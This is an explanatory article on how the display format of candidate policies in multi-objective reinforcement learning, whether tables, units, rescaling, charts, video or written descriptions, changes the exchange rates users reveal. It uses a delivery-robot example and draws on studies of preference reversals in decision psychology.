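# How the display format of candidate policies changes the tradeoffs people state

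## What the user is shown, and how a choice becomes a tradeoff

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to act well by several measures at once. A delivery robot, for instance, might learn to deliver many parcels and also to keep clear of pedestrians. The measures often conflict, so training usually produces a number of candidate policies, each a complete rule for acting in every situation the system may meet. The user then has to choose the balance they want. They may see the candidates as rows of numbers, a chart, video of the system at work or a written account, and their choice can depend on the display format.

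### Why training ends with a choice

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a single number, the reward, after each action and learns to maximize the total. An engineer who cares about several things has to combine them into that number. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. The engineer sets a large penalty for a flood, a reward for power and a penalty for unmet irrigation demand, trains the system, looks at what it does, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. They object that the engineer tries only some of the possible weightings, and that doubling the reward for power may not double the power produced. They also think someone else, such as a government, should decide how much flood risk to accept for how much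 electricity, whereas here the engineer decides by guesswork before anyone has seen the options.

The multi-objective approach keeps the rewards apart. After each action the system receives a list of rewards, one per objective, and each policy π has a value vector, the list of its expected scores:

V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Each r is a list of rewards, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over all the ways a run might go. A rollout is one run of a policy from start to finish. The value vector describes the average of many rollouts, so any single rollout may look better or worse.

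Policies scored on several objectives often can't be ranked the way single scores can. Suppose that robot policy A makes 12 deliveries an hour with 2 near misses (moments when the robot almost hits someone), policy B makes 9 deliveries with 1 near miss, and policy C makes 8 deliveries with 2 near misses. C can be discarded because B is better on both objectives, but neither A nor B is better than the other on both. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the value vectors (lists of scores, one per objective) of the policies that no other available policy dominates, so it includes those of A and B. Hayes and colleagues note that value vectors give only a partial ordering, and that going further requires someone to add information about how much each objective matters.

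Users can state their priorities before training, during it or afterwards. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, a survey of methods for helping people choose, find that asking during or after training is typical, since people facing a complex problem can seldom state their priorities in advance, even roughly. Choosing among the solutions is still a large task, because five objectives can produce hundreds of them and the user usually wants one.

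The system can also work out the user's priorities from a few answers and do the searching itself. According to *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on learning several objectives from people's preferences, the Promptable Behaviors system infers the weight a user puts on each objective from demonstrations, comparisons of trajectories (recorded stretches of behaviour) or language. All three kinds of input lead to the same set of weights. This is convenient, but it causes trouble if a person would express different priorities depending on the kind of input.

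### One pair of policies in four formats

The plainest format is the value vectors themselves:

| Policy | Deliveries per hour | Near misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 1 |

Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) write in *Objective-Behavior Alignment* that decision makers typically see policies only as value vectors, although policies with similar scores can behave quite differently. The numbers are exact, but the reader has to work out the comparison, such as that policy B makes a quarter fewer deliveries than policy A and has half as many near misses.

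A bar chart shows the same four numbers as lengths. If both objectives share an axis from 0 to 12, the gap in deliveries is three times as tall as the gap in near misses. If each objective has its own axis, ending at the higher of the two scores, the gap in near misses fills half the height and the gap in deliveries only a quarter. Both charts are accurate. Miettinen (2014), in *Survey of Methods to Visualize Alternatives in Multiple Criteria Decision Making Problems*, often favours rescaled values when the objectives have very different ranges, because otherwise the user may struggle to see similarities and differences. Miettinen also says that a display should not lose too much information or add any that the designer did not intend. The robot example suggests that the second requirement is hard to meet, since every choice of axis makes one objective look bigger or smaller relative to the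 other.

Video shows the policy at work, but a whole rollout might last hours, so in practice the user watches a short clip. Robot A has a near miss every half hour on average, and B has one every hour. If the near misses fall at random, about one in fifteen two-minute clips of A will contain one, and about one in thirty clips of B. Most pairs of clips would therefore show two robots moving without incident, one a little faster than the other. If the designer picks clips that do contain a near miss, the user sees one for each robot and can't tell that A has twice as many. But the clips show details that the table leaves out, such as how close the robot came to a person, how fast it was going, and whether the person looked alarmed or just stepped aside.

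A written description of A might read: "This robot hurries. It delivers about twelve parcels an hour, and roughly twice an hour it nearly runs into somebody." A description of B might read: "This robot hangs back at corners. It delivers about nine parcels an hour and has a close call about once." The writer can keep the figures, as here, or replace them with "often" and "seldom". Either way, the writer must choose verbs, and "hurries" adds a judgement that is not in the value vector.

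### From a choice to an exchange rate

Whatever the format, the user answers "A" or "B", and a learning system has to turn that letter into a tradeoff. The usual way is to assume that the user adds things up. Count each delivery as worth 1, and say that a near miss costs the user as much as k deliveries. The number k is the exchange rate between the two objectives: how many deliveries the user would give up to avoid one near miss. Then

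worth of A = 12 − 2k

worth of B = 9 − k

difference = (12 − 2k) − (9 − k) = 3 − k

A makes three more deliveries than B but has one more near miss. Someone who picks A therefore thinks avoiding a near miss is worth less than three deliveries (k < 3), and someone who picks B thinks it is worth more (k > 3). Papers on multi-objective learning often express the same tradeoff as weights that sum to 1, where the borderline k = 3 corresponds to a weight of 0.75 on avoiding near misses and 0.25 on deliveries.

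A single choice gives only one bound on the user's exchange rate, and further pairs narrow the range. If the same user then chooses between B and a policy with 11 deliveries and 2 near misses, the borderline is k = 2. A user who chose A in the first pair and B in this one has an exchange rate between 2 and 3.

Suppose the user picks A from the table but B after watching clips. The table answer implies k < 3 and the clip answer implies k > 3, so a learner that treats answers as strict constraints cannot find a value of k that fits both.

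Most learners are more forgiving, because people are inconsistent even when nobody changes the format. They use a choice model, a formula for the probability that a person picks one alternative over another. The most common in this field is the Bradley-Terry model. As Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, explain, it passes the difference in worth between the two alternatives through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. For the robots, with an added factor m for how consistently the user answers, this gives

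P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(3 − k)))

With m = 1, a user whose exchange rate is k = 2 picks A with probability 0.73, a user with k = 3 with probability 0.5, and a user with k = 4 with probability 0.27. A larger m means less choice noise, which is variation in answers that does not come from a change in the exchange rate. The user with k = 2 picks A more than 99 times in 100 at m = 5 but only 55 times in 100 at m = 0.2, although they would give up the same amount for safety in both cases.

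The model removes the contradiction because any value of k now allows both answers. When a learner that holds m fixed sees one A and one B, the best-fitting value is exactly k = 3. Suppose a user answers as if k were 2 when reading the table and as if k were 4 when watching clips. If the learner pools equal numbers of both kinds of answer, about half of them favour A, and it estimates k at 3, an exchange rate that describes the user in neither format. The pooled answers to this one pair would not reveal the error. The pair fixes only the product m(3 − k), so a drift towards even odds could equally come from noise.

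The arithmetic also assumes that k stays the same however many near misses there are. Real users may disagree, since one near miss an hour might be tolerable and a second unacceptable. A policy C with 10 deliveries and 1.8 near misses would be on the Pareto front, since neither A nor B dominates it. Yet C scores higher than A only if k is above 10, and higher than B only if k is below 1.25, so no fixed exchange rate makes C the best of the three. A user who prefers C has preferences that this formula cannot express. Hayes and colleagues give this as one reason for keeping objectives separate. The problem is milder for a single pair like A and B, where k can stand for the number of deliveries that would offset that particular extra near miss.

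Drago and colleagues object that many learning methods treat it as a failure when a person declines to choose between options because objectives such as speed and safety conflict, and discard the response. They argue that the response is informative because it shows where the conflict lies. They propose a model with four possible answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. Most of the experiments on display formats force a choice, so some answers that change between formats may come from people who would have preferred not to choose.

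### How a format can change the answer

A change of format could turn an A into a B in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

The format may add or remove information. The user who read "2 near misses" had to imagine what a near miss was. If the video shows the robot stopping a hand's breadth from a toddler, the user has learned something about the downside of A and can sensibly switch to B. A video can also leave information out, as with the two-minute clips in which nothing happens. If this explanation is right, the difference between formats should shrink in an experiment that gives both groups of participants the same facts.

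Two displays can also show the same facts but make different ones easier to use. Kleinmuntz and Schkade (1993), in *Information Displays and Decision Processes*, argue that the form, organisation and sequence of a display make some decision strategies easier and others harder, and that people switch strategies accordingly, balancing effort against accuracy. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1993), in *The Adaptive Decision Maker*, explain people's choice of strategy by the same balance. A user looking at the bar chart with separate axes can quickly see that the near-miss bars differ more, and may stop there. The same user with the table might work out that they must decide whether one near miss is worth three deliveries. This fits Miettinen's reading of the literature, which is that tables are better for extracting exact values and graphs for seeing relationships quickly. Miettinen adds that the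 experiments conflict too much to say which a decision maker should have. Providing extra information does not settle the choice of display either, because it can make people more confident in a decision while making the decision worse.

Finally, the format may change which question the user thinks they are answering. A user who sees a table of hourly averages may think they are deciding how to run the robot for months, while a user who sees a pair of clips may judge only which of two short performances went better. Hayes and colleagues similarly distinguish people who care about the average over many runs from those who care about how each single run turns out, as a patient cares about their own treatment. These two groups can prefer different policies. A written account may also lead the user to answer as a pedestrian who has to share the pavement with the robots rather than as their owner,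 and a user who chooses A as owner and B as pedestrian has not contradicted themselves.

In the first case, a designer would probably trust the better-informed answer. The middle case is harder, because the user had the same facts both times and may have no settled view that would make either answer wrong. In the last case, the designer has to decide which question they meant to ask.

### Preferences formed while answering

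Psychologists have long considered that people may have no settled view. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, starts from the assumption in theories of rational choice that a person's preferences should not depend on how the options are described (description invariance) or how the person is asked (procedure invariance). Two decades of experiments had contradicted both. Slovic concludes that people facing important, complex or unfamiliar decisions often have no stored ranking and instead construct a preference when asked, a view he credits to Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1992), in *Behavioral Decision Research*, and to their book of the following year. People form these constructed preferences from whatever the question makes prominent.

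One of Slovic's cases involves an exchange rate much like the robot's, but with money instead of deliveries. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% of respondents took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four figures missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. The experimenters used that value to infer which programme each person ought to choose. For example, if the missing figure was the $55 million cost of the programme that saved more lives, a respondent who filled in a lower sum was implying that $55 million was too much. By this inference, only 4% favoured the programme that saved more lives. The researchers' explanation was that choosing lets people pick whichever option is better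 on the most important attribute, while filling in a number forces them to weigh quantities.

This experiment changed the method of asking but barely changed the description of the programmes, so it is evidence about procedure and only indirectly about display. It shows that two reasonable questions about the same facts can produce very different exchange rates. A learner given only the choices would infer a much higher price for a life than one given only the filled-in figures.

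Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) conclude in *Measuring Constructed Preferences* that measuring preferences is more like architecture than archaeology. The person asking helps to build the values, and so needs something like a building code. Osika and colleagues cite research on constructed preferences as a reason to ask users late, when they can see the real options. The same research implies that how those options are displayed will help shape the answer.

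Not everyone accepts the strong version. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, agree with another critic that the constructed view may be an overcorrection, and hold that inherent preferences, or dispositions, are everywhere and matter a great deal. A user who will not tolerate near misses, whatever the benefit, will pick B from a table, a chart or a video. Slovic himself reports that two teams of economists eliminated a well-known inconsistency between choosing gambles and pricing them, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Somebody choosing a robot policy once, with no penalty for an inconsistent answer, is in a very different position. Display format probably matters most for users in the middle, whose k is near 3 and who have never had to think about it.

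It is hard to say how much the display format matters in current machine learning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training systems from people's judgements of their outputs, Lambert (2026) calls the design of interfaces for collecting preferences "more of an art than a science". Lambert says that the effect of subtle interface changes on users is not well studied, and that how to measure it in the data is an open question. Lambert is writing about language models, where a rater (a person whose comparisons help to train the system) typically compares two pieces of text.

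There are exceptions in robotics. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a study in which raters compared simulated robot behaviours either in pairs or through an interface for comparing whole groups. In the same amount of time, the group interface led to better policies in seven of ten sessions, with an average reward of 1,043 against 648. The researchers scored the policies against a "true reward", so the result shows how well an interface lets raters convey a goal. The result doesn't show whether either interface would have changed the tradeoffs raters themselves would make.

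## Rows of numbers: how units and side-by-side comparison shift the choice

Even with a table of value vectors, the designer has to pick a unit for each column and decide whether the user sees the candidates together or one at a time. Researchers have studied both decisions with phone plans, dictionaries and CD players, and found that either one can reverse which option people prefer.

### The same plans in larger and smaller units

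Burson, Larrick and Lynch (2009), in *Six of One, Half Dozen of the Other*, asked 106 undergraduates at the University of Michigan to compare two mobile-phone plans, one more reliable and the other cheaper. One group read the first two columns below, and the other read the last two.

| Plan | Dropped calls per 100 | Price per year | Dropped calls per 1,000 | Price per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
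| Reliable | 4.2 | $384 | 42 | $32 |
| Cheap | 6.5 | $324 | 65 | $27 |

Both groups had the same facts in different units, which can be converted by multiplying by 10 or dividing by 12. Yet in the group that saw yearly prices, 53% preferred the cheap plan and 31% the reliable one. In the group that saw dropped calls per 1,000, 23% preferred the cheap plan and 69% the reliable one. The rest of each group was neutral.

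These answers imply different exchange rates between money and reliability. The reliable plan costs $5 more a month and drops 2.3 fewer calls in every hundred, so the plans are equally attractive to someone who values each dropped call avoided per hundred at 5 / 2.3, or about $2.17 a month. Most students who had a preference valued reliability below that figure in one group and above it in the other. Choice noise is unlikely to explain this, since extra noise would only move the odds towards even, and here the majority preferred a different plan in each group.

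The phone problem changed two units. The same students also compared two film-rental plans, where only the unit for new films changed. The smaller plan added 7 new films a week for $10 a month, and the larger added 9 for $12. When the number of films was given per week, 57% preferred the smaller plan and 33% the larger. When it was given per year, as 364 and 468 films, 38% preferred the smaller plan and 56% the larger.

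Burson and colleagues then showed 63 students an average plan with a price and a target plan without one, and asked what price would make the two equally attractive. When the average plan offered 7 new films a week for $10, students priced a plan with 9 at $11.55 on average. When the films were counted per year, they priced the same plan at $13.82, so the premium for the extra films rose from $1.55 to $3.82. When the target was the worse plan, the discount students wanted grew much less, from $2.80 to $3.17. The yearly numbers are 52 times the weekly ones, but the premium was only about two and a half times as large, so people apparently corrected for most, though not all, of the change in unit.

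The researchers attribute this to people focusing on the number shown and adjusting too little for the range of values it comes from. A gap of 104 films looks bigger than a gap of 2, although each is a 29% increase. Briers, Pandelaere and Lembregts (2011), in *How to make a 29% increase look bigger*, found the same pattern with other goods. For example, more people chose a healthy snack when its label gave the energy in kilojoules, which produce larger numbers than kilocalories.

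*Tipping the scale* (Aribarg, Burson and Larrick, 2017) comes closest to a preference learner's situation. It examines conjoint analysis, which market researchers use to infer from a series of choices how much each attribute matters. Putting an attribute on an expanded scale, such as exercise time in minutes instead of hours, can shift choices towards the options that do well on it, and the method then assigns that attribute more weight. A system that estimates a user's exchange rate from choices between rows of a table could make the same mistake.

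### Whether people ignore the unit or read something into it

People may also read the choice of unit as advice. When a phone company counts dropped calls per thousand, students may take that as a hint that dropped calls matter. Burson and colleagues did not test this. They could have told some students that a computer had picked the units at random, then checked whether the reversal still occurred.

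People read meaning into units. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, start from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners assume that a cooperative speaker gives relevant information in suitable detail. They told students that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks", and asked for the earliest and latest likely finishing dates. The gap between those dates averaged 140 days for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks". In further studies, this kind of effect disappeared when people had reason to think the speaker lacked the relevant knowledge or was untrustworthy.

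These participants inferred precision, though, not importance. The two might be connected, because someone could reasonably give more weight to a figure that looks carefully measured, but the experiments don't show that this happened with the phone plans.

Other evidence favours the simpler explanation that people neglect the unit. In three studies, Schley, Lembregts and Peters (2017), *The role of evaluation mode on the unit effect*, found that the effect appeared when people saw the options together and weakened when they saw them one after another. If the choice of unit hinted at importance, that hint should have been available either way. They propose that people comparing two options side by side ignore whatever the options share, including the unit. Briers and colleagues also found that reminding people of alternative units eliminated the effect. This result is less decisive because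 the reminder might also make the original unit look arbitrary and so cancel any hint.

Herberz, Brosch and Hahnel (2020), in *Kilo what?*, object that earlier experiments often made the numbers larger and the units less familiar at the same time. In their three experiments, 497 participants judged cars from their energy consumption. Their judgements were about 25% more sensitive to differences when the figures were in the usual unit, litres per 100 kilometres. It made little difference whether the unfamiliar unit gave larger numbers (kilowatt-hours) or smaller ones (gallons). Herberz and colleagues suggest that people who have no feel for a unit judge an option only against the other option shown, and so exaggerate the gap. This could apply to Burson's experiments too, since few people think of phone plans or count new films by the year, and the effect of larger numbers can't be separated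 there from the effect of unfamiliar ones.

### One option alone or two together

The number of options on the page also matters. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered an average of $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller. Students who saw only one offered an average of $20 for the larger or $24 for the smaller. The difference between the two groups that saw a single dictionary could have been due to chance, but the reversal between seeing both and seeing one was highly significant.

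Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison, a property he calls low evaluability. A student who sees one dictionary doesn't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but knows that a torn cover is bad. When students see both dictionaries, they learn that one has twice as many entries, so they give the number of entries more weight.

In a further experiment, Hsee tested which attribute people found harder to judge. He asked 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in a fictitious language called KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that students who saw both candidates offered an average of $33,200 to the more experienced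 one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Those who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 and $32,700, respectively. On a scale from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea), students who saw one candidate rated their grasp of how good the grades were at 3.7 and of how good the programming experience was at 2.1.

The best test of the explanation used two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. All 202 students learned that less distortion meant better sound, but only some learned that most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. The average prices were:

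| What students knew about distortion | Seen together: clearer player | Seen together: larger player | Seen alone: clearer player | Seen alone: larger player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | $228 | $204 | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better, and the usual range | $222 | $186 | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, the player students preferred depended on whether they saw one or both. With it, they preferred the clearer player either way. Most of the change came from the larger player seen alone, whose price fell by $79 once students could tell that its distortion was close to the worst on the market. Seeing both players therefore mattered mainly because it gave students information. A second option gives the user a rough idea of what values are possible, and a stated range can do the same. In Burson's experiments, by contrast, both groups already had equivalent facts.

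Hsee also considers whether people give the most important attribute more weight when they compare options. That would explain the dictionary and programmer results, but not why stating the range of distortion removed the reversal, since stating the range should not change which attribute is most important.

The replication evidence is reasonably good, though it mostly concerns follow-up work. In experiments published in 1998, Hsee found that people judging options alone could value the lesser one more highly, such as 7 ounces of ice cream overfilling a small cup over 8 ounces in a large cup that wasn't full. *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023) reports a mostly successful replication of that work. A conference talk about the replication, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025),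 reports that with 403 participants, the effect for options seen alone appeared in all three studies, at 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 originally. Support was weaker for the unsurprising finding that people who see both options prefer the one with more. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports a similar reversal with gambles. People preferred the riskier gambles when they saw them separately and the safer ones in pairs, whether they were choosing or naming prices.

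Showing the user the candidates together gives them more information, but it can also draw attention to a difference that hardly matters in use. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, questions whether seeing options together or separately is reliable. Marginal Revolution's post of the same name (2018), which discusses his argument, suggests that a dictionary with 20,000 entries may usually be worse than a smaller one, since it is heavier and takes longer to search.

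Some experimental evidence supports this worry. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, describes a repeat of a study in which people predicted how happy they would be with various outcomes, such as selling 80 or 160 copies of a book. People who saw the outcomes side by side predicted a larger difference in happiness between them than people who each saw only one outcome. The catalogue classes the replication as mixed overall. The owner of a delivery robot is in a similar position, because they compare policies once and then live with one.

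### What this means for value vectors

The table of deliveries and near misses per hour is easier to read than what many systems produce. A value vector is a list of discounted sums, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1 / (1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99 and 1,000 if γ is 0.999. Suppose the robots act once a minute, γ is 0.99, and each event counts as 1. Policy A makes 12 deliveries an hour, or 0.2 a minute, so its entry is 20. The full table shows 20 for deliveries and 3.3 for near misses under A, and 15 and 1.7 under B.

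Changing γ to 0.999 would multiply all four entries by ten, which scales both columns equally. The size of the reward for each event is a bigger problem. If an engineer awards 10 points for a delivery and deducts 1 for a near miss, A's scores become 200 and −3.3, and B's become 150 and −1.7. The robots behave as before, but the gap in the delivery scores grows from 5 to 50. If Burson's results carry over, some users would switch to A. The students could have converted a yearly price back to a monthly one, but the user of this table would need to know γ, the length of a step and the points per delivery to make a similar conversion.

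Hsee's work suggests a different problem for interfaces that show one policy at a time and ask whether it is acceptable. Near misses have an obvious best value, zero, so two an hour looks bad even in isolation. Someone who has never run a fleet of robots may not know whether 12 deliveries an hour is good, so deliveries should count for less when the user sees A alone than when A appears next to B. The same person might reject A on its own but choose it from a table. If both columns are in discounted points, the user may be unable to judge either. Hsee found no reversal when 98 students priced televisions from two ratings whose meaning they did not know. A reversal appeared when he told them that the warranty rating was a number of months.

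### Rescaling makes a score depend on the other candidates

A common response to awkward units is the rescaling that Miettinen often favours, usually to a scale from 0 to 1. The usual formula is

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where the lowest and highest scores come from the candidates on display. On a range of 0 to 12, 9 deliveries becomes 0.75 and 12 becomes 1. On a range of 9 to 12, they become 0 and 1. For near misses the designer reverses the scale so that higher is better. Adding one useless candidate, a parked robot with no deliveries and no near misses, changes the picture:

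| Candidates on display | A: deliveries | A: safety | B: deliveries | B: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B and a parked robot | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

In the first row, A and B look like exact opposites. Any two policies on a Pareto front with two objectives would look like this, whether they differed by three deliveries an hour or three a year. In the second row, B is worse than A by a quarter of the delivery scale and better by half of the safety scale. A user who cares equally about the two columns would have no preference in the first row but would choose B in the second, even though nobody wants the parked robot.

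The same problem affects weights that a system stores. If the user puts weight w₁ on rescaled deliveries and w₂ on rescaled safety, their exchange rate in real deliveries per near miss is

k = (w₂ / w₁) × (range of deliveries / range of near misses)

With equal weights, k is 3 / 1 = 3 when only A and B are shown, and 12 / 2 = 6 when the parked robot is added. A system that learned "equal weights" from one set of candidates and applied them to the other would double or halve the penalty for a near miss. This follows from the arithmetic, so it would happen even with a perfectly consistent user. Real users may also react to the range itself. Hsee and colleagues argue that business-school applicants with admission-test scores of 590 and 610 will seem further apart to someone who thinks scores run from 550 to 650 than to someone who thinks they run from 400 to 800.

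### What a designer can do, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to replace discounted points with natural units such as deliveries per hour. This requires counting events in rollouts, and some objectives, such as smoothness of movement, have no everyday unit. The count can also conflict with the score the system optimizes. A policy that makes many deliveries early in a run and then slows down may have a high discounted sum but a poor hourly average.

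Even with natural units, the designer has to choose a time period for each column. If policy A works eight hours a day, "12 deliveries an hour" beside "5,840 near misses a year" is accurate, but it creates the same distortion as in the phone-plan experiment. Using the same period for every column avoids this distortion. The designer can also show each figure in two units, since Briers and colleagues found that reminding people of other units removes the effect. With ten candidates and five objectives, however, the table would grow from 50 numbers to 100.

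A reference point, such as the performance of a human courier, helps a user who has no idea what counts as good. But it can also create a pass mark. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on an unfamiliar test score. The average ratings depended on what else the students knew:

| Information given | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
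|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Worst is 1,100, best is 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who knew only the average saw a clear difference between 1,200 and 1,300 but little between 1,300 and 1,400. If a designer says that a human courier makes 10 deliveries an hour, policy A looks like a success and policy B a failure. If the designer says 8, both look fine and the user may pay little attention to the difference.

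Students who knew the best and worst scores told all four apart, which supports stating a range and keeping it fixed whichever candidates are shown. A fixed range also gives stored weights a stable meaning, but it is hard to decide where the range should end. A range from 0 to 60 deliveries an hour would put A at 0.2 and B at 0.15, and the user might dismiss a difference that matters to the business. A tight range might lead the user to give weight to a difference that doesn't matter, and nobody knows the best achievable score before training. If a later policy makes 14 deliveries on a scale that stops at 12, the designer must either show a score above 1 or redraw the scale and convert every weight the user has already given.

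## Tables, heat maps and parallel coordinates in a search for the preferred option

A user can compare two or three rows of numbers directly, but training may produce hundreds of candidate policies. The user then has to search through them, and the display can affect which candidates they consider as well as how they judge a given pair. *A Comparison of Representations for Discrete Multi-Criteria Decision Problems* (Gettinger, Kiesling and colleagues, 2013) compares three displays in this kind of search. The paper comes from multi-criteria decision support, a field that builds software for people choosing between options with conflicting objectives.

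### Searching by aspiration levels

The search in their experiment relies on aspiration levels, each of which is a score the user would like to reach on one objective, such as at least 9 deliveries an hour. In a simple version, the software hides every option that falls short, and the user looks at what is left and tightens or loosens the levels until they find an option they like.

Suppose training has produced six robot policies, including A and B from before, and that the owner also cares how often someone has to change the battery:

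| Policy | Deliveries per hour | Near misses per hour | Battery changes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2.0 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 1.0 | 4 |
| D | 11 | 1.5 | 7 |
| E | 10 | 1.2 | 6 |
| F | 8 | 0.8 | 5 |
| G | 7 | 1.1 | 2 |

No policy here dominates another. The owner first asks for at least 9 deliveries, which removes F and G, and then for at most 1.5 near misses, which removes A. Asking for at most 5 battery changes leaves only B. The owner would like more to choose from, so they relax the last level to 6, and E comes back. They pick E, which makes one more delivery an hour than B but has 0.2 more near misses an hour and needs two more battery changes a day.

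The order of these steps can matter because people set levels in response to what they see. If the levels were fixed in advance, the same policies would remain whatever the order. An owner who began by asking for at most 4 battery changes would have been left with B and G, and might never have looked at E. A display that makes one objective easier to read could therefore affect the final choice by changing which objective people start with.

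The search also makes it harder to infer an exchange rate. A and E need the same number of battery changes, but A makes two more deliveries and has 0.8 more near misses. A learner that treated E as the owner's choice from all six policies would conclude that k, the owner's exchange rate, is above 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 deliveries per near miss. But the owner removed A by setting a limit on near misses, and may never have weighed its extra deliveries against its extra near misses.

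### How each chart draws the same scores

A table prints one policy per row, and the user can usually sort it by any column.

A heat map keeps the rows and columns and colours each cell according to its score. The software usually has to rescale the objectives first. On a scale from 0 for the worst of the six policies to 1 for the best, E scores 0.6 on deliveries, 0.67 on safety and 0.2 on battery changes. If darker means better, its row would have two fairly dark cells and one pale one. A user can quickly find a row with no pale cells, which may favour policies that are moderately good at everything. The choice of colours could matter too. Dimara, Valdivia and Kinkeldey (2017), in *DcPAIRS*, point out that colours carry meanings, such as red for danger, and that designers think these meanings can influence preferences. They were discussing colours that identify attributes, but the same concern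 would apply to a heat map that coloured low delivery scores red.

In a parallel coordinates plot, each objective has a vertical axis, and the axes stand side by side. Each policy is a line that crosses every axis at its score. E's line starts at 0.6 on the deliveries axis, rises to 0.67 for safety and drops to 0.2 for battery changes. The lines for A and B cross between the first two axes because A is better on deliveries and B on safety. Such conflicts are easy to see between neighbouring axes, but to compare deliveries with battery changes, the user has to trace each line across the safety axis or reorder the axes.

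Parallel coordinates also show gaps. On the safety axis, A is at 0, the next policy, D, is at 0.42, and the other four are between 0.67 and 1. A user who sets an aspiration level by dragging a marker up the axis might well stop in the gap just above A. The same gap is hard to notice in an unsorted table. With many policies, though, the lines overlap. *Visualisation with treemaps and sunbursts in many-objective optimisation* includes an example with 50 solutions, most of which a reader can't tell apart. Hiding unsuitable policies therefore improves this plot more than it improves a table, where adding rows doesn't make each one harder to read.

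Later experiments also use scatterplot matrices and radar charts. A scatterplot matrix has a small scatterplot for every pair of objectives, so three objectives need 3 plots and five need 10. The user sees each conflict between two objectives directly but has to find the same policy's dot in every plot. A radar chart arranges the axes like the spokes of a wheel and joins a policy's scores into a polygon. If every score doubles, the polygon's area quadruples, so a user who judges by area will exaggerate the difference between policies.

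### Search behaviour and the choice weeks later

Gettinger and colleagues compared tables, heat maps and parallel coordinates in a laboratory, varying the complexity of the problem and taking users' characteristics into account. They recorded objective measures of the search and participants' opinions of it. They also assessed the quality of the solutions and how well participants understood the problem, and carried out a second evaluation several weeks later.

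The display considerably influenced how people searched but did not appear to affect long-term consistency. Participants' opinions also differed from the objective measures in some respects.

Equal consistency across displays doesn't show that the displays led people to the same choices. Suppose that most people with a table choose B, most people with parallel coordinates choose E, and nearly everyone makes the same choice a month later. Consistency would be the same in both groups, even though the display had changed the choice. Testing for this requires comparing the options each group chose. Equal consistency does count against a large difference in choice noise, because people with noisier choices would repeat them less often. It can't show that people had a settled preference before the search, because someone who constructs a preference in the first session may remember it in the second.

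*An Experimental Comparison of Two Interactive Visualization Methods for Multicriteria Portfolio Selection* compared heat maps with parallel coordinates for choosing a portfolio, meaning a combination of items to select together. People who used parallel coordinates found the method easier, thought the selection took less effort and felt less conflicted about the decision, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the time they took. The parallel coordinates group also explored the available portfolios more. They may have looked at more options because each one felt less demanding to consider, in which case the display could have led them to portfolios that the other group never examined. People's decision-making styles also strongly influenced what they thought of each display.

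Related research on interactive optimization, where a person guides an algorithm towards the solution they want, often measures the user's comfort. Afsar and colleagues designed a questionnaire about the user's cognitive load, how well the method captured and responded to their preferences, their satisfaction and their confidence in the final solution. They used it in an experiment that assigned three search methods to different groups. The answers help a designer choose a method people will tolerate, but they don't show whether the same person would have reached a different solution with another method. Because the experiment compared search methods, it also provides little evidence about charts.

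### Accuracy needs a right answer

Other researchers have asked which chart leads to the best decision. Answering that requires a standard for judging decisions, and there is no obvious one for value vectors, since each of the six robot policies is the right choice for somebody. Cibulski and Bruckner (2025) note that most decisions have no formal definition of correctness and so no definite best solution.

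Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2018), in *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support*, tried to get round this by judging each participant's choice against their own priorities. They compared parallel coordinates, scatterplot matrices and tables. Participants first did simple reading exercises to check that they understood the chart, then chose between holiday packages. They also reported how they felt about the attributes of a holiday, and the researchers scored a choice as more accurate the more closely it matched those reports.

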